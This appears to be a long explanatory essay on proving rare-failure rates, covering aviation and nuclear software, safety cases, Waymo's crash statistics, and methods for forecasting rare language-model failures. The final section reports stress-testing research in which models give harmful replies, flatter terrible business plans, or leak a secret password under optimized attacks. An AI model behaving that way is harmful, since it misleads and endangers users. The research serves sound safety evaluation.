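If the old version fails once in a million demands and the assessor is 90% confident that the replacement is at least as reliable, the worst-case chance of failure on a demand is about 10%. Nearly all of that comes from the chance that the new version is worse, because the calculation assumes that it would then fail every time. The old version's record therefore hardly affects the result. Testing quickly rules out failure on every demand, and after 1,000 demands without a failure, the worst case is again about 4 in 100,000.

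An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one still can't treat the two as the same. Suppose the old version has a 90% chance of being fault-free and a 10% chance of failing on 1 demand in 100. If the same is true of the new version, then after 1,000 clean tests its chance of failing on the next demand is about 5 in 100 million. But the update might have reduced the fault's failure rate to 1 in 1,000 without removing it. The new version would then be better, but the fault would be much harder to find, and after the same 1,000 clean tests the chance of failure would be about 4 in 100,000, roughly 800 times higher.

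Frequent updates therefore make it difficult to build a long record. A developer who releases a new version every month never has more than a month's experience with the current one. Results from earlier versions count only to the extent that evidence about the changes justifies carrying them over.

### Aviation's safety record

Aviation authorities' guidance for critical software, DO-178B and later DO-178C, prescribes development and checking methods but sets no numerical failure rate. A draft of DO-178B acknowledged that existing methods couldn't estimate such rates with enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini objected that the authorities were in effect requiring a very low failure probability and then accepting evidence that couldn't establish it.

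Daniels and Tudor reply that the approach has worked. About 27,000 commercial jets were in service when they wrote. They report that in nearly 30 years, no airliner carrying passengers had been destroyed because software developed under this guidance failed to meet its requirements.

This is good evidence for aviation's development methods, and much better than anyone had in 1993. But it excludes accidents in which the requirements were wrong, including the two 737 MAX crashes. Excluding them makes sense for judging how well programmers follow a specification, although passengers' safety also depends on the specification being right.

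The record also covers many aircraft, programs and versions, so it can't show that a particular new program meets the target. Even an exceptional record for one family of aircraft isn't enough to show that the target was met. Zhao reports that the Airbus A320 and its sister models had made about 80 million flights by 2013, and that the flight-control systems of Airbus fleets had apparently had no critical failure. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 4 in 100 million flights. If an average flight lasted two hours, that would still be about 20 times the hourly target.

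The A320's software may still have met the target, and may even have been far better than required from its first flight. Littlewood and Strigini claimed only that nobody would know developers had achieved such reliability until after a great deal of use, not that they couldn't achieve it. The first passengers on a new aircraft have to rely on evidence from before it entered service.

### Asking less of the software

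One way to avoid the problem is to design a system that stays safe even if its software fails. Under British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s, no one could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a protection system needed to be more reliable than that, its designers had to add other safeguards.

In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini reported that the protection system for a proposed British reactor was required to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, compared with one in ten million for the Sizewell B reactor twenty years earlier. They still believed their basic argument but denied that they had set a universal limit on what anyone could demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence. A few lines of code in a reactor's protection system are much easier to assess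 than a nationwide air traffic control system.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It usually divides an overall claim into smaller ones. For flight-control software, these might be that the requirements cover every dangerous situation, that the program meets them, that the tests resemble real flights and that the pilots can take over if the software fails. Tests, proofs, inspections and service records support each claim. The developer has to show that the system is safe, so nobody has to prove that it will fail, as Thiokol's engineers felt they had to the night before the Challenger launch.

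Setting out the argument like this helps reviewers find gaps, but confidence in each part can make them overconfident in the whole. If the overall claim depends on four independent smaller claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 81%.

Separate lines of argument can reduce that doubt, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose a proof and a long test each give 90% confidence that a program is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are misleading is 1%. But if both rely on the same list of requirements, and there is a 5% chance that the list omits a dangerous situation, the chance that both are misleading is at least 5%. Assuming independence would understate the risk, just as it would for two versions of a program.

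Littlewood and Strigini complained in 1993 that people usually combined different kinds of evidence informally and often unconvincingly. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues argue for stating the remaining doubt as a probability, although they expect that probability to depend partly on expert judgment. A developer who wants approval has an incentive to understate the doubt, which is a good reason for an independent review of the case.

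Doubt about whether a safety case is correct limits how low a failure rate it can support. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the argument contains a mistake that hides a fault that would crash the aircraft on its first flight. The risk on that flight is then at least one in a million, even if the estimate from the rest of the argument is correctly one in a billion. To support the lower figure, the people making the argument would have to be almost certain that they had made no such mistake, and few people have ever been that reliable at any task.

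## Driverless cars: from mileage calculations to a road record

Driverless cars have an easier target than airliners, because human drivers kill people fairly often. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is one death in about 3.7 million hours, or roughly 270 times the rate the airliner target allows. Demonstrating even this rate by test-driving would take an enormous distance, which Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organization RAND.

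### How many miles would be enough?

Under the rule of three, test cars would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock imagined a test fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. That fleet would need 12.5 years to cover the distance. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

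Measuring the death rate takes much longer than putting a limit on it. If a fleet has $x$ deaths, the 95% interval extends about $1.96\sqrt{x}$ deaths either side, so the relative error is $1.96/\sqrt{x}$. To bring that down to 20%, the fleet needs

$$x=\left(\frac{1.96}{0.2}\right)^2\approx 96$$

Cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach 96 deaths, which would take the test fleet 400 years. Distinguishing two similar death rates takes even more driving. If the cars were 20% safer than people, they would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant improvement. If they were only 5% safer, they would need 215 billion miles.

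| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| No worse than human drivers, after no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| An improvement of 20% (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

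The number of events needed is the same in every column. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a fleet reaches that number in about a seventieth of the distance. But a low injury rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate, since a car could avoid most minor collisions and still do badly in the rare collisions that kill people.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Their conclusion has held up well. Waymo (2026), the taxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, reports driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, it covers the imaginary fleet's yearly distance in less than six weeks, but it reached that scale only by putting driverless taxis into service.

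### Three serious crashes in 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo calculates that they had 55 fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas, a reduction of 94.82%. By that calculation, human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes, and Waymo's cars had 3.

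With only three crashes, luck could make a large difference. For rare, independent events, the exact 95% interval comes from the Poisson distribution, and for three crashes it runs from 0.62 to 8.8. Dividing both by 58 puts Waymo's rate between 1% and 15% of the human rate. The same method gives narrower intervals for less serious crashes:

| Outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
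|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

These intervals allow for luck in Waymo's counts but treat the human benchmark as exact.

The reported reduction in serious crashes has grown with each release. Waymo put it at 92% after about 170 million miles and 94% after 220 million. These figures fit a total that stayed at three crashes while the number expected from human drivers over the same distance grew. That is good news, but it doesn't show that the cars improved, because a fleet with a constant low crash rate could easily have gone that long without another serious crash. Some recent crashes may also be missing from the count, because Waymo relies on police reports to confirm how badly people were hurt and marks a case "unknown"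 if it can't get the report in time.

### The comparison for deaths

The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, none of which appears to have been Waymo's fault. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* reports that in one, in San Francisco, a human driver ran into stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo. In another, in Arizona, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind as it slowed to turn into a parking lot.

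The third crash happened in Dallas in August 2026, when an SUV hit a man who had entered the road. Police said he fell into the opposite lane, where a Waymo hit him, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car*. Waymo said he struck the left rear of its car, which had slowed to about 5 miles per hour.

Dallas is outside the five areas in Waymo's analysis, and August is after its cutoff. The other two crashes are presumably among Waymo's three serious ones. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles. Two deaths are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 8% to 244% of the national one.

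The national rate isn't a very good benchmark because it includes freeways and country roads. It also counts deaths per vehicle mile, although a fatal collision between two cars involves both. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), gives a better figure. On non-freeway roads in four of Waymo's five areas, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would have about six in 271.3 million miles. Waymo's two are two-thirds fewer, but the 95% interval runs from 96% fewer to about 20% more. If the ratio stayed at one to three, Waymo would need roughly another 130 million miles, or about eight months of driving, to rule out the human rate.

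Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately, and doesn't publish such a comparison. It argues that its cars avoid the leading causes of fatal crashes, such as speeding and drunk driving. It also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when replacing the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when replacing the other driver. This is useful evidence, but reconstructing human crashes can't reveal a new kind of crash that only software would cause.

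A few events could still change the figures. A July crash in Los Angeles left a woman critically injured (ABC7 San Francisco, *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California*, 2026), and a November crash in Phoenix involving two Waymo cars left another person with life-threatening injuries (Wong, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, 2026). Waymo counts each of its cars separately, so the Phoenix crash could count twice. Together with the Dallas death, these crashes could raise the total from three to seven. By mid-November, the number expected from human drivers would have risen to about 75. If there were no other serious crashes, Waymo's reduction would then be 91%.

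### Where the human benchmark comes from

Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where its taxis operate. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They give more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most, because dense areas tend to have more crashes. The resulting benchmarks are 0.39 serious crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix, so a single national figure would be unfair to a company that drives mostly in big cities.

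The benchmark counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The average US crash involves about 1.8 vehicles. Comparing Waymo's crashed cars with the number of human crashes would therefore make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is.

Under-reporting is harder to handle. Waymo has to report every crash with an alleged injury to federal regulators, while people fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. In the comparison for all injuries, Waymo therefore divides the human count by 0.68. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%, and the number avoided would fall from 841 to about 513. Waymo was too confident when it announced in September that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. It concedes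 that the 32% is a national estimate and that under-reporting may vary by place.

Waymo makes no such correction for serious crashes. If people fail to report some of those too, the true reduction is larger than 95%.

### A check by outside researchers

Teoh and colleagues dealt with under-reporting differently. They read the crash reports that companies had filed with regulators for July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 crashes, 159 met that standard or might have. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (interval 60% to 75%).

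The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The judgments were subjective, and in seven of the 64 crashes nobody knew how badly anyone was hurt. Counting all seven as injury crashes would lower the reduction to about 72%.

The study also gives separate injury rates for human drivers in each city, so it can be used to test Waymo's benchmark. The table shows these rates divided by 0.68, the divisor Waymo uses, alongside Waymo's figures.

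| Area | Teoh and colleagues | Corrected for under-reporting | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

*Injury crashes of human drivers per million miles.*

The two sources' figures are close in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's benchmark is 3.6 times as high. Much of the difference is probably because Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo gave most weight to the streets its taxis use. Waymo's choice is fairer in principle, but it greatly affects the overall comparison, because San Francisco contributes about 33 of the 58 serious crashes expected from human drivers.

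If Waymo's benchmark for serious crashes in San Francisco were 3.6 times too high, correcting it would lower the expected total from 58 to about 34 and the reduction from 95% to 91%, with an interval from 75% to 98%. The benchmark for all five areas would have to be more than six times too high for Waymo's serious-crash rate to be compatible with the human rate, and nobody has found an error close to that large.

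### Other explanations for the low rate

Waymo's cars are newer than the average car and so have better safety equipment, but this explains very little of their advantage in safety. In an insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims across 25 million miles than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. These figures imply that recent models had only about a fifth fewer claims than the average car.

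Many of Waymo's cars are also empty, so there are fewer people to hurt. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 crashed cars were empty. About 81% of the crashes with empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55% when the car was occupied. Waymo replies that its count includes injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not its car is empty. The reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%, so empty cars can't be the main explanation.

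Differences in the kind of driving are harder to rule out. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Crashes on slower roads tend to be less severe, which could make Waymo look safer than it is. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If that means Waymo drives more at night, when crash rates are higher, the comparison is unfair to Waymo. Nobody has mileage broken down by speed limit or time of day, so neither difference can be properly corrected for. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that Waymo's cars use only urban roads mapped in advance. The cities where Waymo operates also have no appreciable snow. These limits are good reasons not to extend the comparison to other roads, though they don't undermine it on the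 roads Waymo uses.

Critics also ask whether cars that sometimes need human help are really autonomous. Waymo's cars can request information from remote staff in confusing situations, and the company's crash record includes the effect of that help. The whole service's record is what matters to pedestrians, but it shouldn't be credited to the software alone, since the crash rate might change if the remote staff became overloaded.

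The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, distracted or reckless. Waymo defends this because it reflects how people actually drive. The comparison is reasonable for estimating the effect of replacing an average driver, but it doesn't show that a Waymo is safer than a careful, sober driver. To test that, researchers would need to know how many miles careful, sober people drive, and nobody has that figure.

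Waymo's own researchers designed its comparison, but they published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data. The IIHS study is a valuable check, though it relies on mileage Waymo supplied, and two of its three authors had worked with Waymo researchers on guidelines for such studies. Waymo says it is highly unlikely to have missed any injury crashes, because federal rules require it to report them. Those rules don't guarantee honest reporting. Regulators reached a settlement with a rival, Cruise, over its failure to fully report a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. But concealing dozens of serious injuries from police, hospitals and reporters would be very difficult.

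### Faults that a good average hides

Waymo's advantage over human drivers is much larger in some kinds of crash than in others. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles where human drivers would have had 404, a reduction of 96%. In front-to-rear crashes, they had 88 where human drivers would have had 169, a reduction of 48%. Teoh and colleagues found that the other driver usually ran into the Waymo.

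Police usually blame the driver behind in a rear-end crash, but the car in front may have helped cause it. After a Denver crash in August, two drivers claimed that a Waymo had stopped for no apparent reason, according to Westword. Waymo said it was yielding to a pedestrian, and police cited one of the drivers for following too closely. A driverless car that often braked unexpectedly could cause crashes without ever being legally at fault, so Waymo is right to count every crash, whoever is to blame.

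More seriously, the comparison behind the 95% reduction covers only surface streets, so it couldn't have revealed a problem on freeways. California banned Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways after a string of incidents, and Waymo suspended freeway driving everywhere, according to CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*.

Adding freeways to the average might not have revealed it either. Suppose a fleet drives 95% of its miles on streets, where it has a fifth of the human crash rate, and 5% on freeways, where it has twice the human rate. If human drivers crash equally often per mile on both, the fleet's overall rate is

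$$0.95\times0.2+0.05\times2=0.29$$

times the human rate. The company could truthfully report 71% fewer crashes, although its cars were twice as dangerous as human drivers on freeways.

A fault in one narrow situation is even easier to miss. If a fleet's software never stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing, and the fleet met such a bus once every 10,000 miles, its cars would illegally pass about 27,000 buses in 271 million miles. If one pass in 50,000 injured a child, there would still be a 58% chance that the record contained no injuries from this fault.

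Human drivers illegally pass school buses too, but a software fault can make every car in a fleet repeat the same mistake. The best way to find such a fault is to count illegal passes rather than injuries. A handful of passes would be enough to reveal it, just as O-ring damage was a sign of the Shuttle's faulty joint long before an accident. A single incident can also justify an investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board opened one after a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, although the child had only minor injuries.

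### Small fleets and missing mileage

Waymo's record for serious crashes looks much less certain when it is divided by area:

| Area | Miles driven | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 2 | 33 | 1% to 22% |
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 1 | 9.5 | 0.3% to 59% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0 | 10 | 0% to 37% |
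| Austin | 21.1 million | 0 | 3.6 | 0% to about 100% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0 | 1.9 | 0% to about 190% |

Waymo's charts show a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had no serious crashes over the same distance about 15% of the time, so the perfect record there is weak evidence.

A newcomer's record would be even weaker evidence. Kalra and Paddock report that Google's early fleet had 11 crashes in about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. Two involved injuries and none involved a death. Human drivers would be expected to have about one reported injury over that distance. The fleet's true injury rate could have been anywhere from a quarter of the human rate to seven times as high. The cars also usually had trained drivers ready to take over.

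Most other operators don't publish enough information to estimate a crash rate, even with a wide interval. Teoh and colleagues counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, but neither company had released the mileage needed to calculate rates. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) argues that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require companies to report monthly mileage for each location, separated by whether a person was supervising the car, which would be a cheap and useful reform.

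Even accurate crash counts can mislead on their own. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and another 186 by early October 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times. Its driverless mileage there grew much faster, from 5 million miles in 2024 to about 62 million over the next 18 months. That works out to almost 14 crashes per million miles in 2024 and at most 6.5 afterwards. Part of that drop is probably artificial, because in June 2025 regulators stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes.

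### Learning from deployment

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software, so they are weaker evidence about the current one. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total, and that splitting them by version would leave too few for a useful comparison. Both points are fair, and the figures for March to June 2026 illustrate the second. Waymo recorded no new serious crashes in that period, over a distance in which human drivers would have had about eight. By the rule of three, its rate could still have been more than a third of the human rate.

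The company uses simulations, other tests and a safety case to approve a new version, rather than relying on the road record. It then checks the result against crashes on the road. Kalra and Paddock recommended a similar approach for regulators, with pilot programs and rules designed to change as evidence accumulates.

Waymo also argues against waiting for perfect cars, citing a RAND study in which releasing cars slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That argument is sound if the cars are in fact safer at release. But as with a new aircraft, the decision to release them has to depend on evidence gathered beforehand.

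Starting small limits the harm if the evidence of safety is wrong. Waymo's driverless cars covered only 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020, compared with 20.9 million in 2024. Even if they had been ten times as dangerous as human drivers, the expected number of serious crashes in that first year would have been less than 0.1, so the lack of serious crashes was almost no evidence of safety. At that stage, a developer can learn much more from minor collisions, near misses and traffic violations, which are common enough to reveal an unsafe car before it has seriously injured anyone.

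## Language-model failures too rare to appear in a test

Waymo needed years to drive 271 million miles, whereas people send language models billions of queries a day. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each query, it will fail on average once a day at a million queries a day and 1,000 times a day at a billion. At a million queries a day, the chance of at least one failure on a given day is about 63%.

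If a failure occurs once in a million queries, a test of 1,000 queries has about a one-in-1,000 chance of showing it at least once. By the rule of three, it would take about three million queries without a failure to show that the rate is no higher than one in a million. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) therefore expect failures that nobody saw during development to become prominent after release.

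A tester can put the same question to a language model 10,000 times, whereas nobody could launch the Space Shuttle *Challenger* again under identical conditions. With access to the model's internal numbers, the tester can also calculate how likely a bad answer was even when the model gave a good one. These probabilities can serve as near misses, showing that a failure was possible, as O-ring damage did on earlier Shuttle flights.

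### Risky questions and unlucky answers

Suppose people show a chatbot their business plans, and one reply in 10,000 lavishly praises a terrible plan. Every terrible plan may have a small chance of getting this praise, or a few unusual ones may get it every time while the rest never do.

As with the even and split customer-service agents, a tester has to submit the same plans repeatedly to find out whether every terrible plan has the same small chance of getting a dishonest reply or some plans have a much higher chance. If the chance is equally small for every plan, a user who asks twice will almost certainly get at least one honest reply.

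Most safety tests ask each question only once or a few times, so they reveal little about how much the answers vary. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this variation for five small open models. They used 313 requests that a safe model should refuse, without any of the tricks people use to get around refusals. They first took a single reply to each request, built from the most likely word at every step, and then drew 10,000 random replies. An automated judge decided which replies were harmful.

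| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one reply each | With at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

When Olmo-3-7B answered each of 313 requests once, it gave a harmful reply to one of them. When it answered each request many times, it gave at least one harmful reply to 56. Many of these requests had a very low chance of getting a harmful reply, so a single reply missed them. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe when they answered each request once, but not after 10,000 replies.

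### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Drawing 10,000 replies to every query takes a lot of computation, and it still covers only the queries in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to forecast how risky the riskiest query will be in a deployment much larger than the test.

Testers start with the failure probability of each test query, which is the chance that a random reply to it shows the failure. They can often calculate this without waiting for a failure. For example, if the failure is naming Sydney as the capital of Australia, they can read off the probability that the model assigns to that answer, even if it nearly always gives Canberra.

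The next step converts each failure probability $p$ into a score, using natural logarithms:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with the failure probability, from −1.53 at 1% to 0.37 at 50% and 4.60 at 99%. It has no upper limit, so a line drawn through the scores can rise indefinitely without implying a probability above 100%.

Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries with a score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample, shows that the highest values of many kinds of data follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, in which the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line as the score rises:

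$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the score that one query in $n$ will exceed, they set $S$ to $1/n$ and solve for the score, which gives $-(\log n+b)/a$. Then they convert that score back into a probability.

In an invented test of 1,000 questions, the failure is a false answer. The riskiest question gets a false answer 1% of the time, and the tenth riskiest 0.01% of the time. A real forecast would use the ten highest scores, but a line through these two, with $a=-3.32$ and $b=-11.98$, is enough to show the method.

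| One question in | Chance of a false answer | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | −2.22 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1% | −1.53 | Test |
| 10,000 | 10% | −0.83 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 32% | −0.14 | Forecast |

The probabilities are $10^{-4}$, $10^{-2}$, $10^{-1}$ and $10^{-0.5}$, so the exponent halves each time the number of questions grows tenfold. In a deployment of 100,000 questions, the riskiest one should get a false answer about a third of the time. If the line holds, there should be about six false answers in total.

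A tester who asked each of the 1,000 questions once would have had a 98% chance of seeing no false answers. By the rule of three, that result would be compatible with up to 300 false answers in 100,000. The forecast of six is much more useful if it is right, but it depends heavily on a few questions. If the riskiest one got a false answer 2% of the time instead of 1%, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 questions would rise from 32% to 49%.

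### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested their method mainly on dangerous chemical and biological information, with model-written queries about 19 substances. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest failure probability in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were that close.

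They compared this with a simpler log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries instead of a line to the top ten. The log-normal method underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, while the line still did so 34% of the time. The line is clearly better, because an underestimate is the more dangerous mistake: it makes a model look safer than it is.

Some of the misses were also very large. The line's average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. But because many of the probabilities were tiny, the average gap between forecast and truth was less than two percentage points.

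Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword. This is quick, but it misses replies that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled replies and checked whether a relevant keyword appeared anywhere in them. Their forecasts of whether the riskiest query would fail more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

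The largest deployments in Jones and colleagues' experiments had a few hundred thousand queries. They think the same line could extend to billions with only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending the line across six powers of ten, and in one of their experiments the forecasts overestimated by more the further ahead they went.

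### Sampling from a less truthful copy

Forecasting from the riskiest queries requires a good estimate of each query's failure probability. Getting that estimate by drawing replies one at a time takes a lot of compute, which importance sampling can reduce. Testers draw replies from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, then give each failure less weight to correct for the alteration.

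Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Canberra 99.9% of the time and Sydney 0.1% of the time. An altered copy says each half the time. Sydney is 500 times as common in the copy, so each "Sydney" from the copy should count as 1/500 of a failure. If 100 replies from the copy include 50 that say Sydney, the estimate for the original model is

$$\frac{50}{100}\times\frac{0.001}{0.5}=0.001$$

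or 0.1%, which is correct. The typical error with 100 replies is about a tenth of the estimate. Direct sampling from the original model would need about 100,000 replies to be that precise.

In general, if $p(x)$ is the original model's probability of giving reply $x$ and $q(x)$ is the copy's, the estimate from $k$ replies is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $h(x)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average as long as the copy can produce every failure that the original can.

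An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a single test. Suppose the original model also says "Melbourne" 0.9% of the time, which brings its true failure rate to 1%, but the copy says it only once in 100,000 replies. A sample of 100 replies from the copy will almost certainly contain no "Melbourne", and the estimate will be about 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. In the rare sample that does contain one, that reply has a weight of 900, and the estimate jumps to about 900%. These errors cancel out over many samples, but a tester normally has only one.

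The copy therefore has to fail in roughly the same ways as the original, only more often. Angell and colleagues searched for altered copies that came close to this. Their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 direct samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The saving is far smaller than in the Sydney example because a real model can fail in a huge number of ways, and no copy reproduces them all in the right proportions.

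They also tested two of the models for two milder failures, flattery and false answers, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each failure. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer failure.

The comparison with direct sampling can't confirm the lowest estimates. Angell and colleagues left out requests that produced no harmful reply in 10,000 direct samples, though a method for rare failures would be most useful for those requests. One of their estimates is about 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check with any feasible number of direct samples.

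This version of importance sampling requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so outside researchers can't use it on most commercial models. It also produces failures on purpose, which is fine when the failure is flattery but could be dangerous when the model is an agent that can act on the internet.

Other methods break a rare failure into steps that are each fairly common. If one reply in ten is mildly flattering, one in ten of those is more flattering, and so on through six levels, then one reply in a million reaches the top level. A tester can estimate each step from a modest sample and multiply the results. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses such a method and proposes a better way to score estimates of exactly zero. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, an estimate of zero is off by only 0.01 percentage points,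 but its error as a ratio is infinite. The proposed score stays finite and lets testers penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

### Rewording the question

A precise estimate for one question may be a poor guide to the same question in other words. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make a harmful reply more likely. The probability of a harmful reply often changed by several powers of ten, a far larger shift than rewording caused for the agents in the Princeton study. For one request to Phi-4, the probability went from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful of the 25 rewrites.

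Users need no skill to find such a wording, since a large enough group will try most of them by chance. Developers should therefore estimate the risk over many wordings. Angell and colleagues tried this by using a random 30% of all 7,725 rewrites to predict the highest risk among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but nearly every request had rewrites in both groups, so the result shows that the method works for new wordings of familiar requests, an easier task than predicting the risk of new requests.

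### When the line doesn't hold

The straight-line forecast assumes that the highest scores in deployment continue the pattern in the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) checked this assumption on real user messages marked as toxic, with failure defined as starting the reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest failure probability was too low for all eleven models, in one example by a factor of about 60.

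The line can be wrong because the true pattern curves, even if the test queries are a fair sample, or because the riskiest kind of query is too rare to appear in the test. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 prompts almost always contained at least one. No method that uses only the ordinary prompts can reliably predict how a model will respond to such an attack.

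Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the kinds of query change after release. They suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial. That should help with ordinary users, but attackers adapt to the model, and people find new uses for models as they improve.

### Training for predictable failures

Schwarzer and Niekum changed the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small "test" and a large "deployment", used the test to forecast the highest risks in the deployment, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error.

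The researchers tested the new method on a small language model instructed never to reveal a secret password. The squared forecast error on new passwords fell by a factor of about 60, so the typical error shrank by a factor of almost 8. Training the model only to leak less reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training made leaks far rarer. In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping into traps. The new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for a better score did just as well. The new method was better only after the researchers also applied a simple correction to both sets of forecasts.

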